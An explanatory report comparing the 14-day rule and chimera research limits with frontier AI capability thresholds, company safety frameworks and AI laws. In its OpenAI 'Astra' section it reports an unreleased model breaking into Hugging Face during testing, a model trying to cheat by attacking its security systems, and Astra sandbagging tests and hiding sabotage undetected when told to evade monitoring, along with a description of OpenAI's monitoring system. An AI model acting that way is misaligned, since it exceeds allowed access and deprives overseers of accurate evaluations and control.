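# What the Governance of Human-Animal Chimera Research Can Teach About Limits on Frontier AI Capabilities

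## What is a human-animal chimera, and why compare its rules with limits on AI?

A human-animal chimera is an animal, or an animal embryo, that contains living human cells. Biologists make chimeras to study disease and early development, and some hope to grow human organs for transplant inside pigs. The limits on this work grew out of limits on human embryo research that go back more than forty years. They include a cap on how long a human embryo may grow in the laboratory, committees that review experiments before they start, and lists of permitted and forbidden experiments. AI companies and governments are now writing their own limits, which set levels of ability at which an AI model must have stronger safeguards or its development must stop. Whether the biological limits hold lessons for AI depends on how they worked and what they relied on, and understanding that requires a little embryology.

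### Chimeras, hybrids and stem cells

Biologists also use the word "chimera" more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human/Non-Human Chimeras* (2009) defines a chimera as any single organism whose cells have different embryonic origins. By this definition, many mothers are chimeras, because a pregnant woman acquires cells from her fetus. The best-known laboratory example is the geep, which researchers made in the 1980s by fusing a sheep embryo with a goat embryo. It has wool on some parts of its body and hair on others.

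A mule is a hybrid, not a chimera. It grows from a horse's egg fertilised by a donkey's sperm, so every cell carries genes from both species. In a chimera, each cell belongs to one species or the other, and the two kinds live side by side. This is why the rules for chimeras depend so much on where the human cells are and how many there are. A pig might have human cells almost only in its pancreas, or throughout its body, including its brain.

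The human cells are usually pluripotent stem cells, which can become any tissue of the body and renew themselves indefinitely. James Thomson and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them from human embryos in 1998. Researchers later learned to reprogram ordinary adult cells into the same state, which let them make stem cells without destroying embryos and from a particular patient's own cells.

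Embryonic stem cells come from very early embryos. A fertilised egg divides and, after five or six days, becomes a blastocyst, a hollow ball of a hundred or more cells with a small clump inside. The clump later forms the body, and the outer layer helps form the placenta. In a pregnancy, the blastocyst attaches to the womb about a week after fertilisation.

About 14 days after fertilisation, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears and marks the start of the body plan. Cells move through the streak and form three layers. The outer layer produces the skin and nervous system, the middle layer produces muscle and blood, and the inner layer produces the gut, lungs, liver and pancreas. *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* explains that biologists also take the streak to mark the end of the period in which an embryo can split into identical twins. The 14-day rule takes its limit from this stage.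 The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* states that nobody should grow a human embryo in the laboratory past the streak's appearance or past 14 days.

### Why researchers put human cells into animals

Some of this work is so routine that few people would think of it as chimera research. To check that mouse stem cells are pluripotent, a biologist can inject them into a mouse blastocyst, breed the resulting animals, and see whether any offspring descend entirely from the injected cells. The same check on human cells would mean producing human babies as a laboratory test. Researchers instead inject the human cells into mice with no working immune system and look for a teratoma, a disorganised tumour with tissue from all three of the embryo's germ layers.

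Other experiments use animals to study how human cells develop. Su-Chun Zhang, also at Wisconsin, turned human stem cells into precursors of nerve cells and transplanted them into newborn mice, as a first step towards repairing damaged nervous systems. The cells spread into several regions of the brain and matured into neurons and supporting cells. Another group put human embryonic stem cells into mouse blastocysts, hoping to see how human cell types emerge. The group also hoped to see how a genetic disease begins by using cells that carry it.

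Thomas, Zimmerlin and colleagues (2021), in *Running the full human developmental clock in interspecies chimeras*, argue that cells grown in a dish get stuck at an embryonic stage. For example, heart muscle cells made from stem cells resemble those of a fetus, and differ from adult ones in the force of their contractions and in their electrical behaviour. They hypothesise that human cells inside an animal might mature as the animal grows to adulthood. The paper also argues for looser limits on US federal funding of chimera research, but the failures it reviews are real. At the time, no one had turned stem cells in a dish, by growing conditions alone, into adult-type blood stem cells that could keep a transplant patient's blood renewed.

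The most ambitious aim is whole organs. Far more patients need transplants than donors can supply, and the human body violently rejects ordinary animal organs. Blastocyst complementation is a way to grow an organ from human cells inside an animal:

1. Researchers disable a gene that the host embryo needs in order to make a particular organ, say the pancreas. Left alone, the embryo would develop without one.
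2. At the blastocyst stage they inject pluripotent stem cells from the donor species.
3. They transfer the embryo to the womb of a surrogate mother of the host's species.
4. As the embryo grows, the donor cells fill the gap. Where the pancreas should form they face no competition from the host's own cells, so the organ grows from them.

The method works between rodents. Researchers injected rat stem cells into mouse embryos that could not make a pancreas, and the mice grew up with a working pancreas made of rat cells. *The lure of human-animal chimera research* (Fenton and Meynell, 2017) recounts that in January 2017 Tomoyuki Yamaguchi and colleagues reported growing mouse pancreases in rats and using them to treat diabetic mice. The same week, Jun Wu and colleagues reported that human cells had survived and integrated in pig embryos. They stopped those pregnancies after about four weeks,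 and the human cells made up far less than one per cent of each embryo. Human cells fared much worse in pigs, which are not close relatives of humans as rats are of mice. Partly for that reason, some researchers turned to a species closer to humans. In April 2021 a US and Chinese team announced the first embryos with both human and monkey cells. According to Life & Letters (2021), the team had grown them in dishes to a stage where organs began to form.

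### What the rules try to prevent

When researchers inject donor stem cells into a blastocyst to make a pancreas, the cells' descendants may end up anywhere in the animal. *The Ethics of Creating and Using Human-Animal Chimeras* singles out the brain and the reproductive system as the places where these cells matter most morally. The rules concentrate on three outcomes: an animal with a human-like brain, breeding by animals that carry human eggs or sperm, and the gestation of a chimeric embryo in a woman or an ape.

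Some evidence suggests that transplanted brain tissue can carry behaviour from one species to another. When researchers moved parts of the neural tube, the forerunner of the brain and spinal cord, from quail embryos into chick embryos, the chicks made sounds typical of quails. Irving Weissman of Stanford University once considered making mice whose brains would consist entirely of human cells. Brookings' *Endowed by Their Creator?* says he planned to watch the mice closely and kill them if they showed a human brain architecture or any other hint of humanness. Such precautions reflect a worry about moral status, meaning how much a being's interests count. If an experiment gave an animal the moral status of a human adult, the experimenters would owe it the treatment a human adult deserves, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says it would be unlikely to receive in a laboratory.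 Nobody knows whether adding human cells could change an animal's moral status in this way, or how many cells it would take and in what arrangement.

The concern about eggs and sperm is that two chimeric animals might mate and conceive a human embryo, since human pluripotent cells can in principle become either. Yet Lab Manager's *Report Calls for Improved Oversight on Chimeric Human-Animal Research* lists inexpensive human eggs and embryos for research among the hoped-for benefits. The rules therefore have to distinguish between producing human eggs and sperm in animals and letting those animals breed.

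A chimeric embryo in a dish stays small, and researchers can end the experiment at any time. If the embryo were gestated in a woman or an ape, it could be born. A newborn that no one could classify as human or animal would strain laws and customs that assume everyone can tell the difference.

Researchers have also looked for technical safeguards. The leader of the pig study proposed deleting the genes for neural development from the human cells before injecting them, so that any cells that strayed into the brain could not grow there. This genetic barrier would supplement any written rules from a committee.

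### The vocabulary of AI limits

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability of its time. Limits on these models mostly take one of two forms.

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which defined safeguards or a halt are required. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, ties each threshold to a particular threat, where the ability would pose an unacceptable risk to society if nobody acted to reduce it. The essay *Smokey, This Is Not 'Nam* quotes an example from the developer Anthropic, in which the threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

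A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Regulators measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A developer can estimate how much computation a model will use before training begins. The model's abilities are harder to predict, and developers test them with capability evaluations, which might include questions about laboratory work or an exercise in breaking into a computer network.

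### Why compare them

Both fields set limits before the feared result existed. In 1994, four years before Thomson derived human embryonic stem cells, an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health unanimously opposed making human-animal chimeras, even if they were never transferred to a womb. It did so even though it endorsed a wide range of embryo research and had no general objection to research on animals. AI developers likewise wrote their first capability thresholds for abilities that models did not yet have.

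British politicians have already drawn the parallel. In a debate on 8 January 2026, Baroness Harding of Winscombe asked the government to consider something like the Warnock committee, the inquiry led by the philosopher Mary Warnock that recommended the 14-day rule in 1984 (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). She argued that the government's AI Security Institute studies what models do, and that somebody should decide what they ought to do. She asked again on 26 January. The minister described the institute's research in reply but did not address the idea of a commission (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026). Three days later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath used her example when he called for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

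Both peers simplify the history a little. They said that embryos could survive in the laboratory for about two days at the time, but *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* gives seven. Lord Hunt also said that Warnock's work on in vitro fertilisation (IVF) came long before the science made it possible, but the first IVF baby was born in 1978, four years before the committee began. *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* also notes that "it is easy to promise not to do something that you cannot do," so an early limit may succeed because it is early.

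A different objection concerns pace. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) cites stem cell research as a technology that moved slowly enough for people to debate it before it was widely used. The paper argues that AI is already everywhere and that strict regulation now would mostly shut down the good uses. This is a serious argument against restricting AI as a whole, but a weaker one against a capability threshold, which can leave today's models alone and apply to abilities that have yet to appear. Speed is still a problem, because if a committee needs a year to agree on a threshold, models may have passed it by then.

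Borrowing rules from another field is common. The National Academies' *Guidelines for Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2005) modelled its proposed oversight system for American laboratories on the way scientists had governed their own work on recombinant DNA (genes spliced together in the laboratory) in the 1970s. Writers on AI governance have often drawn on nuclear weapons, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that do so. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes how the organisation AI Impacts has looked for cases of technological restraint in geoengineering, nuclear power and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

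Embryo and chimera research has had less attention. *AI Needs You*, by Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, comes closest at book length, drawing lessons for AI from the histories of IVF, the space race and the internet. *The Line* (Boyle, 2024) discusses AI and transgenic species together, but its subject is which beings should count as legal persons. No published work appears to compare the chimera rules with AI capability thresholds at length, so the verdicts in the following sections are original argument.

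This report examines what each mechanism did in practice, what conditions it needed, and whether AI meets those conditions. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of frontier AI, shows why the last two questions matter. It argues that the oversight mechanisms people want to borrow for AI developed around slower technologies, inside one country's borders, for risks that people could describe in advance and mostly undo. It adds that an AI system may be able to read the check and plan around it, a difficulty no embryologist has faced. The paper proposes adding something to the design wherever the analogy fails. For example, a biologist who has gone too far with a chimeric embryo can still destroy it, but the developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and modify, cannot recall the copies. A limit that relies on stopping late would therefore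 have to take effect before release.

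## How do AI capability thresholds work in late 2026?

Frontier AI companies set most of the capability thresholds that now apply to their models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published such thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make the strongest models, so their documents matter most. Legislators in the European Union, California and New York have since added rules, which largely require developers to have thresholds but let them choose where to set them.

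### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and the company's policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists it as current (Anthropic, 2026). The policy has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons: one for known weapons in the hands of people with basic technical training, and one for novel weapons that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. The third covers AI systems with enough access and trust inside an important organisation to sabotage it, for example by tampering with the training of their successors. The fourth covers automated research.

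A model reaches the automated research threshold if it can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier teams" in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic tests only for AI research at present, and counts the threshold as met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
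- Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, automation plausibly explains much of the increase, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate of progress here means making two normal years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective computation then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 in one year and 9 × 9 = 81 in two, so doubling the rate means growing by a factor of about 81 in a single year. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this, because doubling the inputs to research need not double its output.

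Anthropic says it has met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing of 10 November in which the company based that finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety report concluding that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. The threshold can apply to a company's whole research effort, and the company can cross it before any single model does.

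Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions based on Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. For automated research, Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its critical AI development work, and systematic tests of how its models behave. It also plans to have at least one outside expert review its reports.

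The policy lists a second, stricter set of measures that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry. At this threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these measures unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would determine the pace of development.

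GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that in the first version of the policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause whenever safeguards were not ready in time. In the present version, it promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving models past the automated research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless rival, which is the situation people worry about most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

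### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI sets thresholds for a danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route from the model to the harm, and tests must be able to measure the ability involved. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be something people could not have caused with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

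Each area has two levels. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical model creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" on its own against many well-defended systems that people depend on. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

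OpenAI and Anthropic both worry about AI that speeds up AI research, but they measure the speedup differently. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is whether a model has, for several months in a row, cut the time needed for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024. Anthropic requires only a doubling of the pace of progress, but from a different baseline. Day 14 of embryo development corresponds to the appearance of the primitive streak, but no such event corresponds to either company's threshold, so each had to choose a number.

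An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects its advice, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. A model at the High level must have strong safeguards before release and suitable security while OpenAI develops it. At the Critical level, safeguards must be in place during development even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model. In all three areas, the framework also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards the Critical level requires.

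This is the clearest instruction to stop in any of the three companies' documents. The halt is temporary, and OpenAI can end it by writing the missing standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company would revise the framework, but two weeks later OpenAI used the existing cybersecurity thresholds to judge its next model.

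### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark the point where a model without extra safeguards could pose a severe risk. The previous version covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, machine learning research, and misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the update merged machine learning research with misalignment and added Tracked Capability Levels.

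Google added the threshold for manipulation in September 2025. *DeepMind Expands Frontier Safety Framework with New AI Risk Domains* describes it as the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in high-stakes contexts". Manipulation is harder to test than cyberattacks, because a successful cyberattack leaves a compromised computer, while a change of belief may have many causes.

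According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal governance body must approve a safety case (a documented argument that the model is safe enough for a particular use) before Google can release a model broadly. This requirement does not by itself oblige Google to stop training a model that has reached a critical level. The analysis of version 3.1 is positive about the tracked levels and a stricter security standard, but describes the new section on governance as thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment. The criticism about internal judgment also applies to the other two companies, although Anthropic provides for outside review in some cases.

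### From threat model to release: the case of Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its Critical threshold for cybersecurity to a model called Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra. The company published an account of most of the steps it took.

The threshold began with a threat model, a description of how the harm could come about. If a model could break into any software, one person could use it to attack military or industrial systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two routes to such harm. A malicious user might direct the attack, or the model might take unauthorised actions. The second route also matters during development, because a model can attack a real system before any customer uses it.

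OpenAI then tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100 per cent. The model might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built an internal version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. All of them were in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

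Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. When the browser opened a file, Astra's attack ran commands on the computer itself. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. The threshold requires such attacks on "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's account describes only a few, so the company had to judge whether the evidence was enough.

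OpenAI reached its finding about Astra in two stages. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that the company could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra had met the threshold. The first, weaker finding was enough for OpenAI to tighten its security controls, pause any work on Astra that did not yet comply with them, and begin monitoring all of Astra's use of software tools.

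A separate incident had made this more urgent. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it intended to release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

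OpenAI's new monitoring system checks a model's internal activity at every step as it produces text, and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff receive a top-priority alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

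Before release, OpenAI tested the safeguards against both routes to harm. To test for misuse, it tried to trick Astra into helping with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of these requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. To test for unauthorised action, it gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did.

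OpenAI concluded that these safeguards reduced the risk enough and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first finding. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first and that paying customers would follow within days. OpenAI restricted the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers.

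OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, also reported that when researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was more inclined than Sol to break security rules in ordinary use, and most of its evidence suggested that Astra was less inclined to do so. But capability thresholds depend on accurate test results, so a model that can hide its ability could appear to be below a threshold it has already passed.

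OpenAI only partly followed its own instruction to halt. It paused a substantial part of the work but allowed other Astra training to continue under stricter controls. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and announced in the same post that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI therefore never formally declared the threshold met while lacking safeguards it considered adequate. The framework did not require any outside body to agree with either judgment.

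### Capability, risk and compute

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, while a risk threshold is based on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a government might set a risk threshold by forbidding any release that adds more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. The expected harm at that limit is 1,000 ÷ 100,000, or 0.01 deaths per year.

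Two models with the same capability can pose very different risks, because safeguards reduce risk without removing the underlying ability. Suppose both models could help a beginner make a biological weapon. One runs on its developer's servers behind filters that block most dangerous requests, while the other is an open-weight model whose filters anyone can remove. Both are past the same capability threshold, but the second is much more dangerous.

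Companies use capability to decide when safeguards are due, partly because they can test it, whereas nobody has good statistics on how often AI causes catastrophes. But the decision to release a model is still a judgment about risk, which companies generally express in words rather than numbers. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but sets no maximum probability. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low" and that severe, pervasive misalignment it does not know about is "very unlikely". Google DeepMind (2025) says it explicitly decides whether a risk is acceptable.

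Anthropic may also argue that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. Judging models by the danger they add is a sensible way to compare one company's choices, but it lets Anthropic accept more risk as its competitors become less careful.

A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model, not on the model's abilities or the harm it could do. A common estimate of that amount is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters would need about 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens, and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train on 20 trillion. Compute is convenient for lawmakers because it is simple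 to calculate, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

### What the law requires

All three of the main laws use compute to decide which models they cover. They then impose duties on the developer.

| Law | Compute threshold | Status in December 2026 | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
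| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

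A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 and signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gives developers a way to show that they comply. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. For each, signatories define levels of risk based at least partly on what a model can do, and decide in advance what they will accept. They agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if its risks are acceptable, so the code can require a developer to stop development as well as release. The developer makes the initial judgment, but the Commission can question it.

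California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and explain how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

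SB 53 also allows the state to fine a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework, which gives voluntary thresholds some legal force. But a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI (2026) has written a separate governance framework to meet the Californian and European rules, and says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

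New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law, but with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban.

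### Do the thresholds forbid anything?

AI capability thresholds mostly attach conditions to a capability rather than forbid developers to reach it. The clearest example is Astra, which reached the highest cybersecurity level in OpenAI's framework and which OpenAI released within a month. Anthropic has declared its automated research threshold met, and its policy requires a delay only if its competitors are far behind or all have strong safeguards. The laws require tests, reports and precautions, but none names an ability a model must never have.

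Strict enough conditions could have the same effect as a ban. If no company could specify adequate safeguards for a self-improving model, OpenAI's instruction to halt would keep it from developing one for as long as the instruction stood. OpenAI has already lost weeks of training and a good deal of computing power because of its conditions. But a company that sets the conditions, judges whether it has met them and can rewrite them has considerable freedom to continue. The 14-day rule, by contrast, does not let researchers continue to a fifteenth day by taking better precautions.

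## Why did embryo research stop at 14 days?

The 14-day rule began as an American proposal and became law in Britain. The two committees behind it needed a stopping point that people with incompatible views about embryos could accept, and several biological changes occur close enough to day 14 to support stopping there. Neither committee claimed that an embryo gains the moral status of a person on that day.

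### The American proposal of 1979

When Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in England, the US government had not awarded a new grant for IVF research since August 1975. Time's *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research* reports that experiments virtually ceased after the grants stopped. Vanderbilt University had an application waiting, but federal rules required the Ethics Advisory Board of the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) to review such proposals before the department could fund them.

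The board reported in May 1979. By then it had held eleven hearings in nine cities and reviewed more than two thousand documents from the public (Matthews, Iltis and colleagues, *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*, 2021). It found IVF research "acceptable from an ethical standpoint", and explained that this meant defensible but still open to legitimate dispute. The board also said the embryo deserved "profound respect", though not necessarily the full rights of a person.

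HEW's board attached conditions. The research had to aim mainly at making embryo transfer safe and effective. People who gave eggs or sperm had to consent specifically to this use. Researchers could not keep an embryo alive in the laboratory past the point when it would normally have finished implanting in the womb, which the board put at 14 days after fertilisation.

The primitive streak, twins and pain became the usual reasons for the limit only later, and the board's conclusions did not mention them. The limit also seemed unlikely to hold back research. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* notes that scientists still struggled to keep embryos alive, and that two weeks seemed more than enough time to study them.

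### How the Warnock committee chose its number

Britain appointed Mary Warnock's committee in 1982. In *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, Franklin reconstructs its work from government files that came to light in 2016. In November 1983 the committee spent a whole day on embryo experiments, and the first paper for discussion was a count of the letters received so far. Eight supported IVF, 123 opposed IVF or surrogacy, and 284 objected specifically to experiments on embryos.

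Most members were nonetheless willing to allow some research. Warnock had told the committee's staff that she had no personal objection to experiments at any stage, but the secretary, Jenny Croft, wrote that Warnock seemed to recognise that public feeling required controls and probably a cut-off. The briefing papers suggested a cut-off at day 5 or 6, when the embryo begins to implant; day 11 or 12, when it finishes; or day 14. The Home Office's chief inspector had suggested 20 days.

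One of the papers pointed out that people who proposed cut-offs tended to base them on how long scientists could keep an embryo alive, and that a technological breakthrough could overturn any limit chosen that way. The committee would do better to set the limit at a change in the embryo itself. The committee's most senior scientist, the developmental biologist Anne McLaren, proposed the appearance of the primitive streak.

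In December the committee settled on 14 days, which some members said scientists already widely regarded as reasonable. The minutes record a limit of "the completion of the implantation stage or 14 days post fertilisation", with a reference to the streak to be added, so the committee had combined the American reason with McLaren's. Seven of the sixteen members dissented on some aspect of embryo research, and Cavaliere (2017), in *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, counts three who opposed the research outright.

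### Do the biological reasons point to day 14?

The primitive streak has the advantage that researchers can see it and, as Matthews and colleagues note, check for it repeatedly without disturbing the embryo. Being visible does not make it morally important, but McLaren had a further argument. She distinguished the few cells that become the fetus, which the committee's papers called "the embryo proper", from those that form the placenta and membranes. She said that if she had to name the stage when she "began being me", it would be when the streak appears.

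The two groups of cells are distinct, but that does not justify setting the limit at day 14. A diagram prepared for the committee showed the disc of cells that grows into the fetus already in place on about day 11. The distinction is also a weak answer to people who value an early embryo for what it could become, since they have no reason to care how many of its cells will end up in the placenta.

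Croft remembered twinning as the argument that persuaded most of the committee. Until about day 15, an embryo can still split, and nobody can tell whether it will become one person, two or none. According to the argument, no definite individual exists yet, so destroying the embryo does not destroy an individual.

The timing is less certain than this suggests. MercatorNet's *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule for embryo experimentation*, an article by an opponent of embryo research, says that embryos can, in rare cases, split as late as 21 days, and cites a rival theory in which twins separate much earlier. The logic is also doubtful, because an embryo that could become two people may already be one individual. A flatworm is one individual even though it can grow into two if cut in half.

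The Warnock committee also considered pain. Chan (2018) explains in *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* that the committee put the start of neural development at around day 17 and subtracted a few days to rule out any possibility of the embryo feeling pain. An embryo without nerve cells cannot feel anything, so this limit should prevent suffering. But the first neural tissue is far from a nervous system that can feel pain, so a concern about pain would also allow a later limit.

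Chan argues that pain was never the main worry. Laboratory animals can feel pain, yet society permits research on them under animal welfare rules. Few people would consider those rules sufficient for human embryos, so the concern must rest on something else, such as the embryo's humanity or potential.

The landmarks fall on about days 11, 12, 14, 15 and 17, which is a decent reason for a limit of roughly two weeks but a poor one for a limit of exactly 14 days. According to Cavaliere, supporters and opponents of embryo research both called the number arbitrary at the time, because nobody could name a morally important difference between an embryo of 13 days and one of 15. Supporters concluded that scientists should be free to continue the research for as long as they could keep embryos alive, and opponents concluded that the research should not start. BMJ's *Why we should not extend the 14-day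 rule* (2021), which defends the rule, calls it "a clever fudge".

### Everyone can count to 14

Warnock accepted part of this criticism. The committee had not chosen 14 at random, Warnock (2017) wrote, but it might have chosen a different number, "though not very greatly different". She thought having a number at all mattered more, because "everyone can count up to 14" and "everyone can keep and examine records". If the law had named only a stage of development, a scientist accused of keeping an embryo too long could have replied that this one was growing unusually slowly. Each case would then have needed its own expert investigation.

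Warnock gave another reason in a 2008 interview that Franklin quotes. She said that if the committee had relied on a developmental point, another scientist would have proposed a different one and called it more important. She wanted a limit that people could mark off on a calendar. The streak and twinning arguments helped justify the 14-day limit, but an inspector could tell whether a laboratory had passed it without accepting either argument or knowing much embryology.

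### From a number to a law

After six years of public and parliamentary argument, Parliament passed the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*. The Act forbids anyone to keep or use a human embryo without a licence, and no licence can authorise keeping or using one after the primitive streak appears.

A further clause of the 1990 Act treats the primitive streak as having appeared no later than the end of a 14-day period, beginning with the day the egg and sperm are mixed. Time the embryo spends in storage does not count.

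Suppose a laboratory mixes eggs and sperm on 1 March. That day counts as the first, so the fourteen days end with 14 March. A slow-developing embryo may still have no streak on 15 March, but keeping it is illegal because the law presumes that the streak has appeared. If the streak appears early, on 12 March, the work must stop that day. If the laboratory freezes the embryo on 5 March and thaws it three years later, the count resumes where it left off. The clause therefore removes the defence that worried Warnock, while the streak remains the official reason for stopping.

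Under the 1990 Act, anyone who does something that no licence can authorise faces up to ten years in prison, a fine, or both. The Act also created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)* describes fourteen sections of the Act that deal with licences and their conditions. Warnock says the HFEA's legal duty of inspection includes making sure that laboratories keep unambiguous records. To check the time limit, an inspector needs to know when the laboratory mixed the eggs and sperm, how long it stored the embryo, and when it ended the experiment. The HFEA also publishes a list of all the research it licenses.

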